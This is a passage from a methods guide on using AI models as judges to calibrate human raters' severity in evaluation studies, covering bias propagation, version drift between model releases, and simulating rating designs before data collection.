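Sunkavalli also found that disagreement between judges about particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in scores, and inconsistency between repeated calls for another 7.8%. Repeating calls reduces only the inconsistency between them. Three calls instead of one would reduce the combined variance from these two sources by 23%, and unlimited calls by 35%. The true error is probably larger, because these figures leave out any mistakes all the judges share.

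The judge's errors on individual responses average out over a rater's batch if the assignment is random, but not if the human raters work on different material. Suppose rater A scores coding answers, rater B scores medical answers, and the judge overrates coding by half a point. A then looks half a point too strict compared with B, so the correction raises A's scores by half a point and copies the judge's bias into the human data.

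Whether AI judges are consistent enough depends on how much the material varies. Across the eight prompts of the Brazilian exam, a judge's relative severity varied with a standard deviation of only about 16 points out of 1,000. Between the Brazilian and English essays, it shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Scoring the same essays with one overall score instead of five separate criteria shifted it by almost as much. Sachdeva and Boudol found that models' severity changed with the group a comment targeted in 82 of 126 model-group combinations. Reversing the order of the survey questions also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag comments. An AI judge is therefore a reasonable link between raters who do similar work under a fixed prompt, but a doubtful one between raters in different languages or specialties, where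 developers most need it.

The judge must also stay the same version throughout. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all of them. The largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 133 points. If a project made that switch between its first and second pools, the second pool's raters would look 133 points too lenient. One model also became unavailable during the study. The simplest protection is to save every response and have a single version score them all at the end. If that isn't possible, the two versions should count as two raters, and both should score the same anchors. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%, while the smallest shift, of 19 points, needed about 100. Measuring a shift well enough to correct it takes more essays than detecting it.

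Even a good judge's scores shouldn't automatically count towards the quality estimates. If a response has one human score and one score from the judge, the two-way model gives them equal weight, so half of the judge's error on that response enters its estimated quality. A developer who wants human judgments can use the judge to estimate the raters' severities and then leave its scores out of the final averages. Some overlap between human raters is still necessary as a check. If 20 bridge responses show a severity gap between two pools that clearly differs from the gap implied by the judge's scores, the developer should use the estimate from the bridge responses.

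### A simulation before collection

The variances in the table of designs assume the plain two-way model. Real raters round their scores, drift, stretch the scale and leave early, so a simulation is a better test of the plan. It starts from the planned list of who scores what and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a quality for each response and a severity for each rater, with a spread taken from a pilot or from earlier projects.
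2. Generate a score for each planned rating, add noise, and round it to the grades that raters will use.
3. Fit the model that the real analysis will use.
4. Compare the estimates with the known values, for the comparisons that matter to the project.
5. Repeat with new random values, and do the same for plain averages.

MacKay and colleagues averaged their results over 100 such runs. A developer also needs to decide how much error is acceptable. To set this limit, Uto simulates a case in which linking isn't needed and takes that case's average error plus two standard deviations. The equivalent here is to run the simulation with the raters' severities already known. If the planned design's error is close to the error from that run, more overlap would gain little.

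If the aim is to rank AI models, the error in each response matters less than whether repeating the study would give the same ranking. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) proposes measuring this by taking pairs of studies with the same design and counting how often every significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second. Repeating a real study many times is expensive, but a simulation can produce hundreds of repetitions. A design can score well by finding few significant differences, so the developer should also count how many it finds.

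The most informative runs are those in which the developer introduces a problem, such as removing a third of the raters, making everyone stricter halfway through, or giving the AI judge a half-point preference for one topic. The worst runs deserve as much attention as the average. When Yeates and colleagues reduced participation to half of the examiners, the median correlation with the original adjustments was 0.78, but one of the five random selections gave only 0.29. If plain averages are more accurate than the corrected estimates in many runs, the plan needs more overlap or the analysis needs shrinkage. Anchors can be added at this stage by editing a list, but it may be impossible to add them after the raters have left.
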